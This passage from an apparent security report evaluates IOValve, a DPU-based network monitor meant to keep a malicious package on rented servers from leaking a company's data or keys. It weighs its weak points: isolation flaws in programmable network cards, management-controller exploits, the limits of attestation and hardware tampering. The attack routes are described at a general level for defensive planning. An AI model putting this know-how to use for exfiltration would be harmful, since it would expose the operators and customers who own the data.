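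The survey assumes that the data centre's owner may cheat and may have hidden hardware inside the servers. This is a harder opponent than the one in IOValve, which trusts the provider's hardware and guards.

The survey's task is easier than our company's in two other ways. First, it can tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak at 5 kbit/s. At that rate, our company's records would take less than three weeks, and a key would take a fraction of a second. Second, the survey relies on deterrence, since a country that cheats loses if inspectors catch it even once. For our company, finding the transmitter after someone has stolen the key would be too late.

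The defences could still be useful to a provider with high-security customers. The think tank IAPS interviewed and consulted 21 security experts for its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that measure its emissions. Independent researchers also find this hardware hard to study because its designs are secret.

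### Weak points in the DPU

A reference monitor is the classic model of a trusted checkpoint. According to *SADRA*, programmable network cards have two of a reference monitor's properties, because host software can neither bypass nor change their checks. A reference monitor must also be small enough for people to examine completely, but the Linux system, drivers and firmware beneath IOValve's code are too large for that.

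*SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC* (Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues, 2024) examines how well three families of programmable network cards isolate the programs running on them. On Marvell's LiquidIO, programs in one mode could read and write all of the card's memory, and the researchers used one program to corrupt another's packets. On Netronome's Agilio, a program could detect from delays whether other programs were encrypting data.

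BlueField reportedly had the best isolation of any known commercial card. Its Arm cores have a protected mode for sensitive code. But the operating system in that mode can still access every program's data, and programs can affect each other through the shared memory bus.

IOValve avoids part of this problem by giving the whole card to one tenant, but its puller could still delay its regulariser through the card's shared memory. Zhou and colleagues' redesigned card, S-NIC, gives each program its own memory, its own part of the cache and a reserved share of the bus to address this kind of interference.

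In simulations, S-NIC reduced throughput by less than 1.7%, but the chip was up to 8.9% larger and used up to 11.5% more power. S-NIC does not hide the size or timing of packets on the network, so it would also need something like IOValve's regulariser. The two would work well together, but a manufacturer would have to be willing to build the S-NIC chip.

*A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) also warns that faulty or compromised code on a card puts everything else on that card at risk. Another solution is to put less on the card. Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) designed TNIC, a network card with a minimal security core whose correctness they verified mathematically. TNIC has a different purpose, which is to help machines in an untrusted cloud work together reliably. But a similar core could perhaps send messages of one size at fixed intervals without Linux, because the task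 is simple.

#### The management controller

The baseboard management controller can restart the server and change what it loads, even when the main processor is off. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI MegaRAC, management software that many server makers use. The flaw let them get past the login and take over the controller.

IAPS lists management networks among the routes thieves could use to take a model out of a data centre. IOValve blocks this route by connecting the controller's network port only to the DPU. However, the host can usually reach the controller through the motherboard. If the malicious package took over the controller, it could send packets to the DPU through that cable, and the DPU would have to handle them as carefully as the data in its buffers. The controller might also remain compromised after the host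 is reinstalled and the next customer starts using it.

Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration, made with NVIDIA, of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it has an interest in stressing this threat.

#### What attestation cannot prove

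Attestation identifies the software the DPU started with, but it cannot rule out that somebody has since exploited a flaw in that software. The company also has to trust NVIDIA, which makes the DPU and vouches for its identity.

The DPU also cannot prove that it is the server's only connection. A genuine card with the right software would return the same response even if a technician had added a second network card next to it. The company must either trust that the provider wired the server correctly or send somebody to inspect it.

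Tampering can also happen before equipment is installed. IAPS warns that attackers could modify cables, cooling equipment or power systems, and considers parts made in China especially risky. A hidden transmitter in a power supply would bypass the DPU. The monitor's software can also be compromised, because a malicious package in the company's build system could end up in the DPU's image and pass attestation.

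#### A small interface or another computer to defend

A company that put a DPU in each of its 1,000 servers would have 1,000 more computers to look after, probably all with the same software and the same flaws. An attacker who takes over a DPU gets its encryption keys and control of its network traffic, and can restart the host with different software. Taking over an ordinary network card would give the attacker much less.

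Using the DPU still seems worthwhile for our company. Without it, a single bug in the host's kernel or GPU driver could be enough to let the malicious package out, and attackers have found many such bugs. The DPU limits the package's escape routes to flaws in a few buffers, the PCIe connection or the management controller. However, a hacker on the provider's side who gets the password to the management controller can bypass the buffers.

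The advantage also depends on running little software on the DPU, because each of the provider's usual services would add code that an attacker could reach. A company that wants IOValve's protection should insist that its DPUs run nothing else.
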